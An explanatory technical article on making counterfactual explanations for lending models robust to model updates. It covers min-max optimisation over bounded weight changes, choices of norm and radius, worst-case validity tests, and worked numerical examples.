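# Min-max robust optimisation for counterfactual explanations that survive changes in a model's weights

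## Counterfactual explanations and why a model update can invalidate them

A counterfactual explanation tells a person how their data would have had to differ for an automated decision to go the other way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the standard example of a lender that turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can use this explanation to understand the refusal, contest it, or raise their income and apply again, without the lender having to disclose its model or the applicant having to understand it. The literature calls the explanation recourse when the lender offers it as advice to act on. Acting on the explanation is the most demanding use because it concerns a decision that the lender has not yet made.

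European law now gives counterfactual explanations some standing. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports a judgment on an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that it could be appropriate to tell such a person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. It wanted people to be able to understand and challenge a decision already taken. Whether the explanation still holds a year later is a separate question that depends on whether and how the model changes.

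### Score, loss and cost

A classifier is a function that sorts cases into classes, here approval and rejection. Its input is a list of numbers about a person, called features, such as income or outstanding debt. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant b, the intercept. The resulting score is w·x + b, where x is the list of features and w is the list of weights. A score of zero or above means approval. Training means choosing w and b so that the decisions agree with past cases as closely as possible.

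Suppose a lender's model has two features, with w = (2, 1) and b = −4. An applicant with x0 = (1, 1) gets a score of 2·1 + 1·1 − 4 = −1, so the lender rejects the application. The points with a score of zero form the decision boundary, the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 4, which separates approvals from rejections. Logistic regression, the most common model of this kind, also converts the score s into a probability of approval, 1/(1 + exp(−s)). A score of zero becomes one half, and the applicant's −1 becomes about 0.27.

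To search for a better x, a computer needs a measure of how far the model is from the desired answer, and one that improves gradually instead of jumping from "no" to "yes". A loss function supplies it. When the desired answer is approval, the log loss is

log(1 + exp(−s)),

with the natural logarithm. It is 1.31 at the applicant's score of −1, 0.69 on the boundary and 0.13 at a score of 2. It keeps falling as the score rises and never quite reaches zero.

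The other quantity is the cost, the effort of getting from x0 to x. Researchers usually measure it with a norm, a rule that gives a list of numbers a single size. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, the L2 norm is straight-line length, and the L∞ norm takes the largest absolute value. A change of (0.4, 0.2) has an L1 norm of 0.6, an L2 norm of about 0.45 and an L∞ norm of 0.4. Wachter and colleagues recommended the L1 norm because it tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the advice easier to follow. They also divided each feature's change by that feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation), so that changes in pounds and years would be comparable.

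### The cheapest counterfactual lies on the boundary

A counterfactual x is valid if the model gives it the desired decision. The natural problem is then to find the valid x with the lowest cost, and the survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, starts from this definition. For models with a usable gradient, most methods replace the strict requirement with a penalty and minimise

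loss(x) + λ · cost(x, x0),

over all the x that the person could actually reach, which rules out advice to become younger. The number λ sets the weight of cost against validity. Wachter and colleagues had first written the objective with a squared error as the loss and with λ multiplying the loss instead of the cost. They solved it repeatedly, raising λ until the model's output came close enough to the target. Later papers moved λ to the cost, and in their convention a large λ means cheap advice.

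In the example, the applicant's score is one point too low. Each unit added to the first feature raises the score by two points, and each unit added to the second raises it by one. The change with the lowest L1 cost therefore raises only the first feature, by 0.5. The resulting counterfactual, x = (1.5, 1), has an L1 cost of 0.5 and a score of 2·1.5 + 1 − 4 = 0, which is the minimum the lender approves.

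In general, the lowest-cost valid counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, where the score is zero. Suppose that a valid counterfactual had a score above zero. Moving it back along the straight line towards x0 lowers the cost, and if the score varies continuously, a small enough move keeps it above zero. The original point therefore did not have the lowest cost. The same argument applies to non-linear models, provided the features can vary freely. If some features change in steps, such as the number of dependants, the lowest-cost counterfactual may lie just past the boundary.

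The penalised objective can leave a small margin past the boundary, depending on λ. With the log loss and λ = 1, the minimum in the example falls exactly on (1.5, 1). Lowering λ to 0.5 moves it to a score of 1.10 at a cost of 1.05, and λ = 0.1 gives a score of 2.94 at a cost of 1.97. Raising λ to 1.2 leaves the minimum at a score of −0.41, which the lender would still reject. A method designed to give valid advice at the lowest cost will use the largest λ that keeps the advice valid, which moves the minimum back to the boundary.

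If the lender retrains the model and the intercept moves from −4 to −4.1, the score of (1.5, 1) drops to −0.1. If instead the first weight falls from 2 to 1.95, the score drops to −0.075. In both cases, the applicant has followed the lender's advice and is rejected again. If small updates are as likely to lower a score as to raise it, a counterfactual exactly on the decision boundary has about an even chance of remaining valid after an update.

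Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) formalised this in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*. They proved that, of two counterfactuals for the same person, the one requiring the smaller change has at least as high an expected probability of failing after an update, provided that the boundary's random movement averages zero. For a linear model whose boundary shifts in parallel by a distance d, they also derived a failure rate of 1 − exp(−ρd), where 1/ρ is the average distance by which counterfactuals clear the old boundary. If they clear it by 0.1 on average and the boundary then moves 0.1 against them, 63% fail. The formula assumes that the search has the same chance of stopping at every step, which simplifies the maths but doesn't closely describe any real algorithm. The theorem doesn't need this assumption, and it implies that methods that minimise the required change favour counterfactuals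 that are more likely to fail.

In the same paper, Rawal and colleagues trained one logistic regression on bail decisions from 1978 and another on decisions from 1980. Both were about 95% accurate. They computed counterfactuals on the first model with the method of Wachter and colleagues, and the second model rejected 98% of them. When they used gradient-boosted trees, a model built from many small decision trees, on the same data, under 1% were rejected. Retraining on a corrected version of a German credit dataset invalidated about 4% of the counterfactuals for logistic regression and 24% for the boosted trees. Neither the accuracy of the models nor their type predicts how many counterfactuals an update will invalidate, so a lender cannot assume that its old advice still holds because the updated model is just as accurate.

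### Why models change and who bears the cost

Lenders retrain a model when conditions change and it loses accuracy, or when they find errors in their records, as in the German credit data. Other updates add no new information, such as retraining from a different random starting point or switching to a new network architecture. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) test counterfactuals against both of these, and against added, deleted and relabelled data, in *Robust to Which Model Change?*.

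Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask a company to erase their data, and the company may then have to update any model trained on it. Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation...*, describe how erasing one person's data on request can invalidate the explanation another person received. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, searched for the training records whose removal would do the most harm, and found cases where removing two of them invalidated up to 95% of the counterfactuals. Two random deletions would rarely match this worst case, but a lender does not choose who asks for their data to be erased.

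Advice can also invalidate itself when many people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine an employer whose model favours applicants who are active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Rejected applicants learn that more activity would help, and many install tools that generate it automatically. Activity then no longer predicts skill, so the model ignores it once the employer retrains it. Advice to get a master's degree would have held up better, because the degree makes people more qualified and a retrained model is therefore likely to keep favouring it.

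All of these causes have time to operate while a person acts on an explanation. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) point out that lowering a debt-to-income ratio can take months and earning a degree takes years. They also note that the person's own circumstances change in the meantime, so the same action may achieve less later than it would today. Robustness to changes in a model's weights does not protect against changes in the person's circumstances.

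The applicant bears most of the loss, having spent money or years following the advice before being refused again. Pawelczyk and colleagues stress that when the model is updated after a data deletion request, the applicant may have had no part in the request and no warning of it. Rawal and colleagues add that a lender loses credibility when it fails to honour its own advice.

Wachter and colleagues suggested two remedies that need no mathematics. A lender could keep a frozen copy of the model for each person it has advised, or promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. Either would solve the problem for the applicant, but the lender would be granting loans based on a model it had replaced, perhaps because the model was wrong. If lenders will not accept that, the advice itself has to be more robust to model changes.

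### From adversarial training to robust recourse

Requiring a margin, such as a score of 1 instead of 0, helps a counterfactual survive a model update, but it is unclear how large the margin should be. Counterfactuals with the same score can also respond differently to an update, because the effect depends on how their feature values combine with the weights that change. In the example, (2, 1) and (1, 3) both score 1. If the second weight falls from 1 to 0.6, the lender still approves (2, 1), which now scores 0.6, but rejects (1, 3), which scores −0.2.

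Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR (RObust Algorithmic Recourse), which searches for the x that minimises the sum of loss and cost under the most damaging weight change within a set limit. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, credit the 2021 paper with formulating this problem and providing the first algorithm for it. In the original tests, ROAR's counterfactuals remained valid on retrained models more often than those of earlier methods, but usually had a higher cost.

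The template was adversarial training, a defence for neural networks. Changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can often make a network misclassify it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as two nested problems. The inner maximisation finds the permitted alteration of a training example that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the network's weights to reduce that loss. Training alternates between the two. Wachter and colleagues had already described such an altered image as "a counterfactual by a different name".

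Like adversarial training, ROAR solves two nested optimisation problems, but it adjusts the data point x to withstand worst-case changes in the weights, rather than adjusting the weights to withstand worst-case changes in the data. It leaves the lender's model unchanged and runs a separate computation for each applicant, with only as many unknowns as there are features.

The analogy is looser in one respect, because an attacker who alters images wants the network to fail, whereas nobody retrains a credit model to defeat a particular applicant. Guarding against the worst update is therefore a precaution, and it requires extra effort from the applicant even if the actual update turns out to be harmless. Upadhyay and colleagues limited this precaution by assuming that routine updates change a model only slightly.

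## Stating the min-max problem and choosing the allowed weight changes

For a linear model with weights w and intercept b, ROAR looks for the x that solves

min over x of max over δ in Δ of [ loss((w + δ)·x + b) + λ · cost(x, x0) ].

Here δ is a list of changes, one for each weight, and Δ is the uncertainty set, which contains every δ the counterfactual should withstand. For a candidate x, each δ in Δ gives a changed model, which gives x a score, and a low score means a large loss. The max picks the δ with the largest loss. The cost does not depend on δ, so it adds the same amount to the total for every δ. The min then chooses the x with the lowest worst-case total. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari, 2024) calls this total the price.

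Suppose the lender's model has weights (2, 1) and intercept −4, and each weight may change by up to 0.1 while the intercept stays fixed. The lowest-cost counterfactual for the current model was (1.5, 1), with a score of 0. If both weights fall by 0.1, its score drops to −0.25 and the log loss rises from 0.69 to 0.83. With λ = 1 and a cost of 0.5, the worst-case objective is 1.33. The min-max solution for λ = 1 is about (1.58, 1), with an objective of 1.32. It scores 0.15 under the current weights but −0.11 under the worst allowed weights, so a model update could still invalidate it. Whether the min-max solution stays valid in the worst case depends on λ, and in this example lowering λ to 0.95 is enough to raise the worst-case score to zero.

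### Penalty, constraint or budget

One can also demand worst-case validity outright. Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, do this for neural networks. For a linear model, their constrained form becomes

minimise cost(x, x0), subject to (w + δ)·x + b ≥ 0 for every δ in Δ.

In the example, the solution is (1.63, 1), with a cost of 0.63 instead of 0.5. There is no λ to tune, and any solution is by definition valid on every model in the set.

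The drawback of the constrained problem is that it may have no solution. If each weight may move by 2, both weights can fall to zero, and every applicant then scores −4 whatever they do, so the constrained problem correctly has no solution. The penalised problem always returns something. Here, with λ = 1, it returns x0 itself, which means advising the applicant to change nothing. Anyone who uses the penalised form therefore has to check the worst-case score of the result separately.

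A third version fixes the applicant's budget. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) minimises the worst-case loss subject to the cost staying within that budget. Since the loss falls as the score rises, this is the same as maximising the lowest score. In the example, an applicant with a budget of 0.5 can raise the lowest score only to −0.25, which is useful to know before they act.

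The three forms can share a solution. If x minimises the weighted sum of worst-case loss and cost for some λ, it also solves the budget problem with a budget equal to its own cost. Any point with a lower worst-case loss at the same or a lower cost would have a smaller weighted sum, so no such point exists. If the worst-case score of x is exactly zero, x also solves the constrained problem.

### The shape of the set

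Upadhyay and colleagues propose two kinds of uncertainty set. A box keeps every weight change between a lower and an upper limit. A ball contains all δ whose norm is at most the radius α. An L∞ ball is a box with symmetric limits. The ball's norm measures changes in the weights and is separate from the norm used for the applicant's cost, which can stay L1 whichever norm defines the ball.

With α = 0.1 and a fixed intercept, the choice of norm has these effects in the example:

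| Norm of δ | What may not exceed 0.1 | Worst weights for (1.5, 1) | Score of (1.5, 1) | Cost of the cheapest x valid in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | (1.90, 1.00) | −0.15 | 0.58 |
| L2 | the straight-line length of the change | (1.92, 0.94) | −0.18 | 0.59 |
| L∞ | each change separately | (1.90, 0.90) | −0.25 | 0.63 |

The differences are small with two features and grow with the number of features. On a dataset with 28 features, an L∞ radius of 0.1 allows a total change of 2.8, while an L1 radius of 0.1 allows only 0.1. Kyaw and colleagues compared the two norms at equal radii for logistic regression on two lending datasets and found that L∞ raised the price by 14% to 210%. Part of that increase comes from using equal radii, because the L1 ball lies entirely inside the L∞ ball of the same radius. Retraining usually moves all the weights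 a little, which a small L1 ball describes poorly. It would be fairer to set both radii from the same observed updates.

### Units, the intercept and features nobody can change

A weight is measured in points of score per unit of its feature, so a radius can't be interpreted without knowing the units. Suppose the first feature in the example is income in tens of thousands of pounds. At an income of £15,000, a weight change of 0.1 moves the score by 0.15. If the lender records income in pounds instead, the same model has a weight of 0.0002, and a change of 0.1 moves the score by 1,500. The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every weight then gives the change in score per standard deviation, and one radius can apply to all of them.

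Standardising also makes it important to let the intercept move. A change δᵢ in a weight alters the score by δᵢxᵢ, and a person who is average on every feature now has xᵢ = 0 for all of them, so changing the weights doesn't affect that person's score. If the intercept is fixed, any counterfactual close to the average will look almost immune to updates, even though a lender that becomes stricter with everyone lowers the intercept. The proofs by Upadhyay and colleagues assume a model with no intercept, but Kostrzewa and Zięba, in their benchmark, describe ROAR's set as covering the intercept too. The simplest way to include it is to add a feature that always equals 1 and treat b as its weight. In the example, with an L∞ radius of 0.1, this lowers the worst-case score of (1.5, 1) from −0.25 to −0.35.

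The outer minimisation, like the ordinary search, considers only values of x that the person could reach, so some features stay fixed. Jiang and colleagues also keep x close to realistic cases by searching only the region spanned by x0 and some nearby training cases that every model in the uncertainty set approves. A simpler approach is to ignore the limits during the search and repair the result afterwards. Kyaw and colleagues did this by moving each finished counterfactual to permitted values, with one category per categorical feature and an age at most two years higher. On the German credit data, the repaired counterfactuals no longer reached the highest levels of validity under their worst weights.

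A model update can change a feature's weight even when the applicant can't change the feature. If the applicant's second feature has to stay at 1, an update can still lower its weight by 0.1. This lowers the applicant's score by 0.1, and the applicant has to make up that loss through the first feature.

### How large a radius

Upadhyay and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 for their real datasets because the continuous features were standardised. For synthetic data with unstandardised features, they searched a grid for the largest radius that kept base validity at its highest, then chose λ in a similar way. This rule gives the applicant as much protection as possible without lowering base validity, but it uses only the current model, so there is no reason to expect the radius to match the size of the next update.

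They also varied the radius with λ held at 0.1. On the German credit and small-business loan data, validity after update stayed high as the radius grew, and the cost rose. On data about student grades, validity fell once the radius passed 0.4, which they took as a sign that such a radius exceeded the real difference between the models. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a counterfactual that is valid on every model in a ball of radius 0.5 is also valid on every model in the ball of radius 0.4 inside it. It seems more likely that the penalised search had stopped finding counterfactuals valid in the worst case, as happens in the lender example with a radius of 2.

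How far models move in practice is a better guide to choosing the radius. For an experiment on prediction errors, Kayastha and colleagues trained logistic regressions on an original and a shifted version of three datasets, and defined a unit of error as half the distance between the two models. The unit was 0.12 for synthetic data, 0.16 for the German credit data and 0.43 for the small-business loans. A radius of 0.1 is 42%, 31% and 12% of the full distances, which are about 0.24, 0.32 and 0.86.

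Whether the updated models lie outside ROAR's set depends on the norm used to measure their distances, which the description of the experiment does not specify. The paper's uncertainty set uses L∞, and the experiment adds the error unit to each weight separately, which suggests that the distances are L∞ too. However, one sentence about keeping the altered weights within bounds refers to L1. If the distances are L∞, at least one weight moved by the full amount, and all three updated models lie outside an L∞ ball of radius 0.1. They also lie outside it if the distances are L2, since even a distance of 0.86 spread evenly over 28 weights comes to 0.16 each. The updates could fit inside the ball only if the distances are L1, because 0.86 spread evenly would then come to about 0.03 per weight. Kyaw and colleagues suspected that on the small-business loans the retrained model lay much further away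 than even their radius of 0.5.

An update outside the set can still leave the counterfactual valid. With a radius of 0.1, 98% of ROAR's counterfactuals for logistic regression survived the update on the small-business loans, although the updated model was trained on both the older and the newer loans. Real updates seldom move every weight in the direction worst for a given applicant. A radius too small for a guarantee may therefore work well in practice, but the evidence for it has to come from tests on retrained models.

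A lender with a history of updates can estimate the radius from its past models. It subtracts each model's weights from those of the next and uses the largest difference in the chosen norm, or a high percentile if it can tolerate some failures. All the models must standardise their inputs with the same means and standard deviations, because changing these can change the weights even when the predictions stay the same. If applicants typically need two years to act and the lender retrains every year, the differences should span two updates.

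Kostrzewa and Zięba used a similar approach with neural networks to set the radius for a different robust method. They simulated ten small updates, each one more round of training on a random sample of new data, and took the largest change in any parameter. The radii ranged from about 0.007 to 0.05, depending on the dataset. When they instead compared networks trained from new random starting points on resampled data, the radii rose to between 0.62 and 0.96, and in a small trial the method found no counterfactual for anyone. Two networks can make similar predictions with very different weights, so a network's radius is meaningful only for the kind of update used to set it. Logistic regression largely avoids this problem because, with the usual penalty on large weights, it has a single best solution, so retraining it on the same data gives the same weights.

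### Updates that no radius covers

*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) defines the distance between two models as the norm of the difference between their parameters. For example, two models with scores −x₁ + x₂ and 0.8x₁ + x₂ are 1.8 apart in the L∞ norm. The definition requires both models to have the same list of parameters. If the lender replaces its logistic regression with decision trees, or adds a layer to a network, there is no δ to bound. The guarantee also covers only weight changes within the radius α, so a counterfactual may or may not stay valid under a slightly larger change. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark, small weight changes altered fewer predictions than any other kind of model update.

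Jabbari handles changes of architecture by replacing the ball with a finite list of competing models, which can mix linear models, networks and trees, and the counterfactual should satisfy all of them. But the models may have no approved region in common, and in the experiments, requiring approval from more diverse models could reduce validity substantially. The list protects only against the models on it, so a lender has to know roughly which models it might switch to.

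### Is the worst case the right target?

The main argument for worst-case protection is that it requires no probabilities. A lender rarely knows how likely each possible update is, and errors in its estimates would carry over into any method that used them. With an uncertainty set, the lender can promise to approve the application if the new weights are within the radius and the worst-case score is at least zero, whatever the reason for the update.

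The main argument against it is that the applicant must make larger changes to guard against models that no lender would use. A ball extends equally far in every direction, so it includes weights that fit the data badly, and Kyaw and colleagues acknowledge that the models it allows may perform very differently from the original. The worst weights also depend on x, so two applicants can have opposite worst cases, and no single update could then harm both as much as their separate calculations assume. Kyaw and colleagues therefore also test against one set of weights per dataset, chosen to do the most harm to all the applicants together.

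One response is to admit only accurate models. In *ElliCE*, Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) start from the Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose training loss is within a tolerance ε of the best. They approximate this set by the ellipsoid ½ δ·Hδ ≤ ε, where the matrix H describes how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their best values, and solve the constrained problem over it. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the loss rises slowly and short in directions where it rises quickly. This answers the objection well for updates that don't change the underlying patterns. But H comes from the old data, and after a change in economic conditions the new model may fit that data poorly and lie outside the ellipsoid. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) moves further from the worst case. It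 replaces bounded weight changes with "naturally-occurring" ones, which emphasises models that are more likely to arise, and its guarantees hold only with a certain probability.

Kayastha and colleagues take a middle course. They keep the L∞ ball but add a prediction of the future model, which may be wrong. The prediction could be as rough as an expectation that the lender will tighten its policy. They then judge a counterfactual by two shortfalls:

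- Robustness is its worst-case price minus the lowest worst-case price that any x can achieve.
- Consistency is its price under the predicted model minus the lowest price that any x can achieve under that model.

Robustness and consistency are both at least zero and, despite their names, lower values are better. The method minimises β · robustness + (1 − β) · consistency. With β = 1, it ignores the prediction and solves the original min-max problem, while with β = 0 it relies on the prediction completely.

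Suppose the lender in the example predicts that the weights will not change, with α = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and a fixed intercept. Relying on the prediction gives a counterfactual that requires a change of size 1.05. Its consistency is 0, but its robustness is 0.15, and it would score −0.43 under the worst weights and fail. Ignoring the prediction increases the size of the change to 1.80, with a robustness of 0 and a consistency of 0.16. If the prediction turned out to be right, the applicant would be making a change 70% larger than necessary.

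In experiments by Kayastha and colleagues, giving up a little robustness often improved consistency a great deal. With β = 0, however, the results worsened sharply as the predictions became less accurate. The approach still needs a radius, because the prediction has to lie inside the ball. It also needs someone to supply the prediction, and Kyaw and colleagues object that the paper offers no concrete way of producing one. A lender can more easily do so than a researcher, since it may already be planning to tighten its lending.

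## Finding the worst weights, the inner maximisation

For a fixed counterfactual x, the inner maximisation finds the allowed weight change δ that gives x the lowest score, because the loss falls as the score rises. Kayastha and colleagues base their proofs on this reduction and treat the price as a function of the cost of x and its score under the changed weights.

### How far the score can fall

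Write (x, 1) for the features with a 1 appended for the intercept, so that δ has one more entry. The changed model then gives x the score

w·x + b + δ·(x, 1).

The worst change δ to the weights minimises δ·(x, 1) while the norm of δ stays within the radius α. Neither w nor b appears in δ·(x, 1), so the worst change depends only on the counterfactual.

The Lp norm of δ is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which gives the L1 and L2 norms for p = 1 and p = 2 and approaches the L∞ norm as p grows. Its dual is the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. L1 and L∞ are each other's duals, and L2 is its own. By Hölder's inequality, |δ·(x, 1)| is at most ‖δ‖_p · ‖(x, 1)‖_q, so the score can fall by no more than α‖(x, 1)‖_q.

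Some δ in the ball always lowers the score by that full amount. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) needs the same fact for a problem in which the data change and the weights stay put, and derives it from the definition of the dual norm, which is the largest inner product that any vector of p-norm at most 1 can reach. The lowest score in the set is therefore

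w·x + b − α‖(x, 1)‖_q.

The last term is the drop. If the intercept cannot change, the same formula holds without the appended 1.

For a box (p = ∞), the drop is α times the sum of the absolute feature values, plus α for the intercept. Each weight moves independently, and the product δᵢxᵢ is lowest when the weight moves by the full α against the sign of its feature, δᵢ = −α·sgn(xᵢ). Kayastha and colleagues prove this by noting that any weight that moved by less than α could move further and lower the score more. The sign of the weight doesn't matter. Suppose a lender gives standardised debt a weight of −0.5 and the counterfactual has a debt one standard deviation below average, so that xᵢ = −1 and debt adds 0.5 to the score. With α = 0.2, the worst update raises the weight to −0.3, so debt adds only 0.3. If the box has unequal limits, the weights of positive features go to the lower limit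 and those of negative features to the upper one.

For an L2 ball, the worst change is −α(x, 1)/‖(x, 1)‖₂. This moves each weight in proportion to its feature and lowers the score by α‖(x, 1)‖₂.

For an L1 ball, the total movement is limited to α, and it does the most damage when all of it goes to the feature with the largest absolute value. The drop is α times that value. The intercept counts as a feature with the value 1, so if every standardised feature lies within one standard deviation of its average, the worst update lowers only the intercept. Kyaw and colleagues apply this single-weight rule to every finite p, but for p above 1 it generally understates the drop, because spreading the change over several weights lowers the score further. For any p strictly between 1 and ∞, the worst change is

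δᵢ = −α · sgn(xᵢ) · (|xᵢ| / ‖(x, 1)‖_q)^(q−1).

Anyone who implements these formulas from the papers should check the signs. In a proof sketch, Kyaw and colleagues add α·sgn(xᵢ) to get the worst weight, but it should be subtracted. Kayastha and colleagues make the same mistake in a worked example, although their lemma is correct. A quick check is to compute the score under the supposed worst weights and confirm that it equals the current score minus the drop.

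In the lender example, with w = (2, 1) and b = −4, the cheapest counterfactual without protection was (1.5, 1), which scores exactly 0. With α = 0.2 and an intercept that can move, the three norms give:

| Norm of δ | Worst change to (w₁, w₂, b) at (1.5, 1) | Worst-case score of (1.5, 1) | Rise in the first feature needed for worst-case validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (−0.20, 0, 0) | −0.30 | 0.667 |
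| L2 | (−0.15, −0.10, −0.10) | −0.41 | 0.723 |
| L∞ | (−0.20, −0.20, −0.20) | −0.70 | 0.889 |

The last column comes from setting the score equal to the drop. A counterfactual (t, 1) scores 2t − 3, and under the box its drop is 0.2(t + 1 + 1). The two are equal at t = 1.889, so the applicant has to raise the first feature by 0.889 from its starting value of 1. Without protection a rise of 0.5 was enough, so guarding against the box increases the required rise by 78%.

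For a counterfactual with 28 standardised features, each one standard deviation from its average, a radius of 0.1 gives a worst-case drop in score of 0.1 for the L1 ball, 0.54 for the L2 ball and 2.9 for the box. In logistic regression, a score of 2.9 corresponds to an approval probability of about 95%, so under the box today's model would have to give this counterfactual at least that probability for it to survive the worst change in weights.

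### A test for worst-case validity

The formula gives a test that takes one line to compute. A counterfactual is valid for every model in the set exactly when

w·x + b ≥ α‖(x, 1)‖_q.

If the score is at least as large as the drop, no allowed change can push it below zero. If the score is smaller than the drop, the worst δ, which is itself an allowed change, produces a model that rejects x. The test therefore passes a counterfactual exactly when every model in the set would approve it.

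It also determines the safety margin a counterfactual needs, which equals the drop and differs from one counterfactual to the next. Dividing the score by ‖(x, 1)‖_q gives the largest radius that a counterfactual can withstand. In the lender example, (2, 1) and (1, 3) both score 1, but under a box (2, 1) withstands a radius of 1/4 = 0.25 and (1, 3) only 1/5 = 0.2. This ratio is the distance from the current weights to the nearest weights that put x on the decision boundary. A lender can compute it before choosing any radius, and can later compare it with the sizes of its past updates.

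Turbal and colleagues derive the corresponding test for their ellipsoid of accurate models, ½ δ·Hδ ≤ ε. Here x includes the appended 1 if the intercept can move. They substitute v = H^(1/2)δ, which turns the ellipsoid into an L2 ball of radius √(2ε), and the L2 result then gives a drop of

√(2ε · x·H⁻¹x).

The worst change is −√(2ε) · H⁻¹x / √(x·H⁻¹x). If H is the identity matrix and ε = 0.02, the ellipsoid is the L2 ball of radius 0.2, and the drop at (1.5, 1) is 0.41 as before. If the training data constrain the first weight more tightly, so that the first diagonal entry of H is 4 instead of 1, the drop shrinks to 0.32 because models that fit the data well can differ less in that weight.

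The test applies to any x, whichever method produced it. Turbal and colleagues use it to filter the training data. They compute the worst-case score of every past case, keep those that reach the required threshold, and offer the applicant the nearest one. This case actually occurred, but reaching it usually requires a larger change than an unrestricted search would, because the nearest suitable past case may be far from the applicant.

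### When no counterfactual can pass

As the radius grows, features with small weights stop being useful for advice. Under a box of radius α, feature i contributes at worst wᵢxᵢ − α|xᵢ| to the score. If |wᵢ| is at most α, this is never above zero, because some allowed update removes the feature's benefit or turns it into a penalty. The applicant then gains nothing in the worst case by moving the feature away from zero, so Kayastha and colleagues' algorithm leaves such features out of the search if they start at zero. In the example, the second feature has a weight of 1, so raising it no longer helps once the radius reaches 1.

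If the radius is large enough, no counterfactual passes, as in the lender example with a box of radius 2. This happens whenever b is negative and ‖w‖_p ≤ α. The change δ = (−w, 0) subtracts w from the feature weights and leaves the intercept alone. Its norm is ‖w‖_p, so it belongs to the set. Under the changed model every x scores b, which is negative, so no x is valid for the whole set.

The condition is also necessary if b is negative and the features can take any value. Suppose ‖w‖_p is larger than α. By the definition of the dual norm, there is a direction u with ‖u‖_q = 1 and w·u = ‖w‖_p. Moving a distance t along it gives x = t·u, with a score of t‖w‖_p + b and a drop of at most α(t + 1). The worst-case score is then at least

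t(‖w‖_p − α) + b − α,

which becomes positive once t is large enough.

For w = (2, 1) the norms are 3 (L1), 2.24 (L2) and 2 (L∞), and these are the radii at which the last robust counterfactual disappears. The required change becomes unreasonably large well before that. Under a box, with the second feature held at 1, the first feature must rise by 0.889 for a radius of 0.2, by 4 for a radius of 1, by 11 for 1.5 and by 67 for 1.9. Limits on real features can rule out a robust counterfactual at much smaller radii. If the applicant cannot raise the first feature above 1.8 or change the second, no counterfactual passes the box test even at a radius of 0.2.

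When the features are standardised, b is the score of an applicant who is average on every feature, so the sign of b shows whether the lender approves that applicant. If b is at least α, this average profile passes the test whatever the norm, because only a change in the intercept can lower its score. The lender can then always offer a robust counterfactual to anyone able to reach the average on every feature. The impossibility result applies to lenders that reject the average applicant.

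### How published code does it

The pseudocode of Upadhyay and colleagues gives the inner maximisation as one line, the argmax of the loss over the set, without specifying how to compute it. The Python library robustx, which collects methods for generating counterfactuals, includes a version of ROAR adapted from the older library CARLA. This version appends a 1 to the features and the intercept to the weights, then computes the gradient of the log loss with respect to those weights. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A linear-programming solver then finds the δ in the box whose inner product with the gradient is largest.

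A gradient normally describes a function only for very small changes, so maximising it over a whole box would give an approximation. For a linear model the answer is exact. When the desired answer is approval, the gradient is

−(1 − σ) · (x, 1),

where σ is the model's current probability of approval. The factor −(1 − σ) is negative and the same for every weight. The inner product of δ with the gradient is therefore largest exactly where δ·(x, 1) is lowest, and that is the worst change already derived.

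At (1.5, 1) the approval probability is 0.5 and the gradient is (−0.75, −0.5, −0.5). With a radius of 0.2, the solver lowers both weights and the intercept by 0.2. The linear estimate from the gradient is that the loss will rise by 0.35, but it actually rises by 0.41, from 0.69 to 1.10. The solver still finds the weights that maximise the loss within the box, and ROAR then evaluates the loss at those weights. Since the solution over a box is always −α·sgn(x, 1), ROAR could take the signs of the features instead of running the solver, which would need less computation.

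Some details of the robustx code could mislead a user. The norm setting changes how the code measures the applicant's cost, but the uncertainty set is always a box. The default radius is 0.01, a tenth of what Upadhyay and colleagues used on their real datasets. The library also uses different losses for the two steps. It updates the counterfactual by minimising the squared difference between the score and 1, a loss that rises again once the score passes 1. It chooses the weights with the log loss, so it finds weights that lower the score even when the score is above 1. If it used the squared difference for this step too, then for a counterfactual that scores 3 it would choose weights that raise the score further, which would not harm the applicant.

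### Projected gradient ascent

In a neural network the score is not a linear function of the weights, and there is generally no formula for the worst δ. The standard substitute is projected gradient ascent, which Mądry and colleagues used to find damaging changes to images. It starts from some δ in the set, often zero, and repeats two steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the current δ, and move δ a short distance in that direction.
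2. If δ has left the set, replace it with the nearest point inside. For a box, this means cutting each entry back to the range from −α to α. For an L2 ball, it means shrinking δ to length α.

On a linear model this procedure approaches the true worst case, because any local minimum of a linear score over a ball or box is also the global minimum. For other differentiable models, Kayastha and colleagues note that it finds only a local maximum of the loss, where no small change to the weights can increase the loss further.

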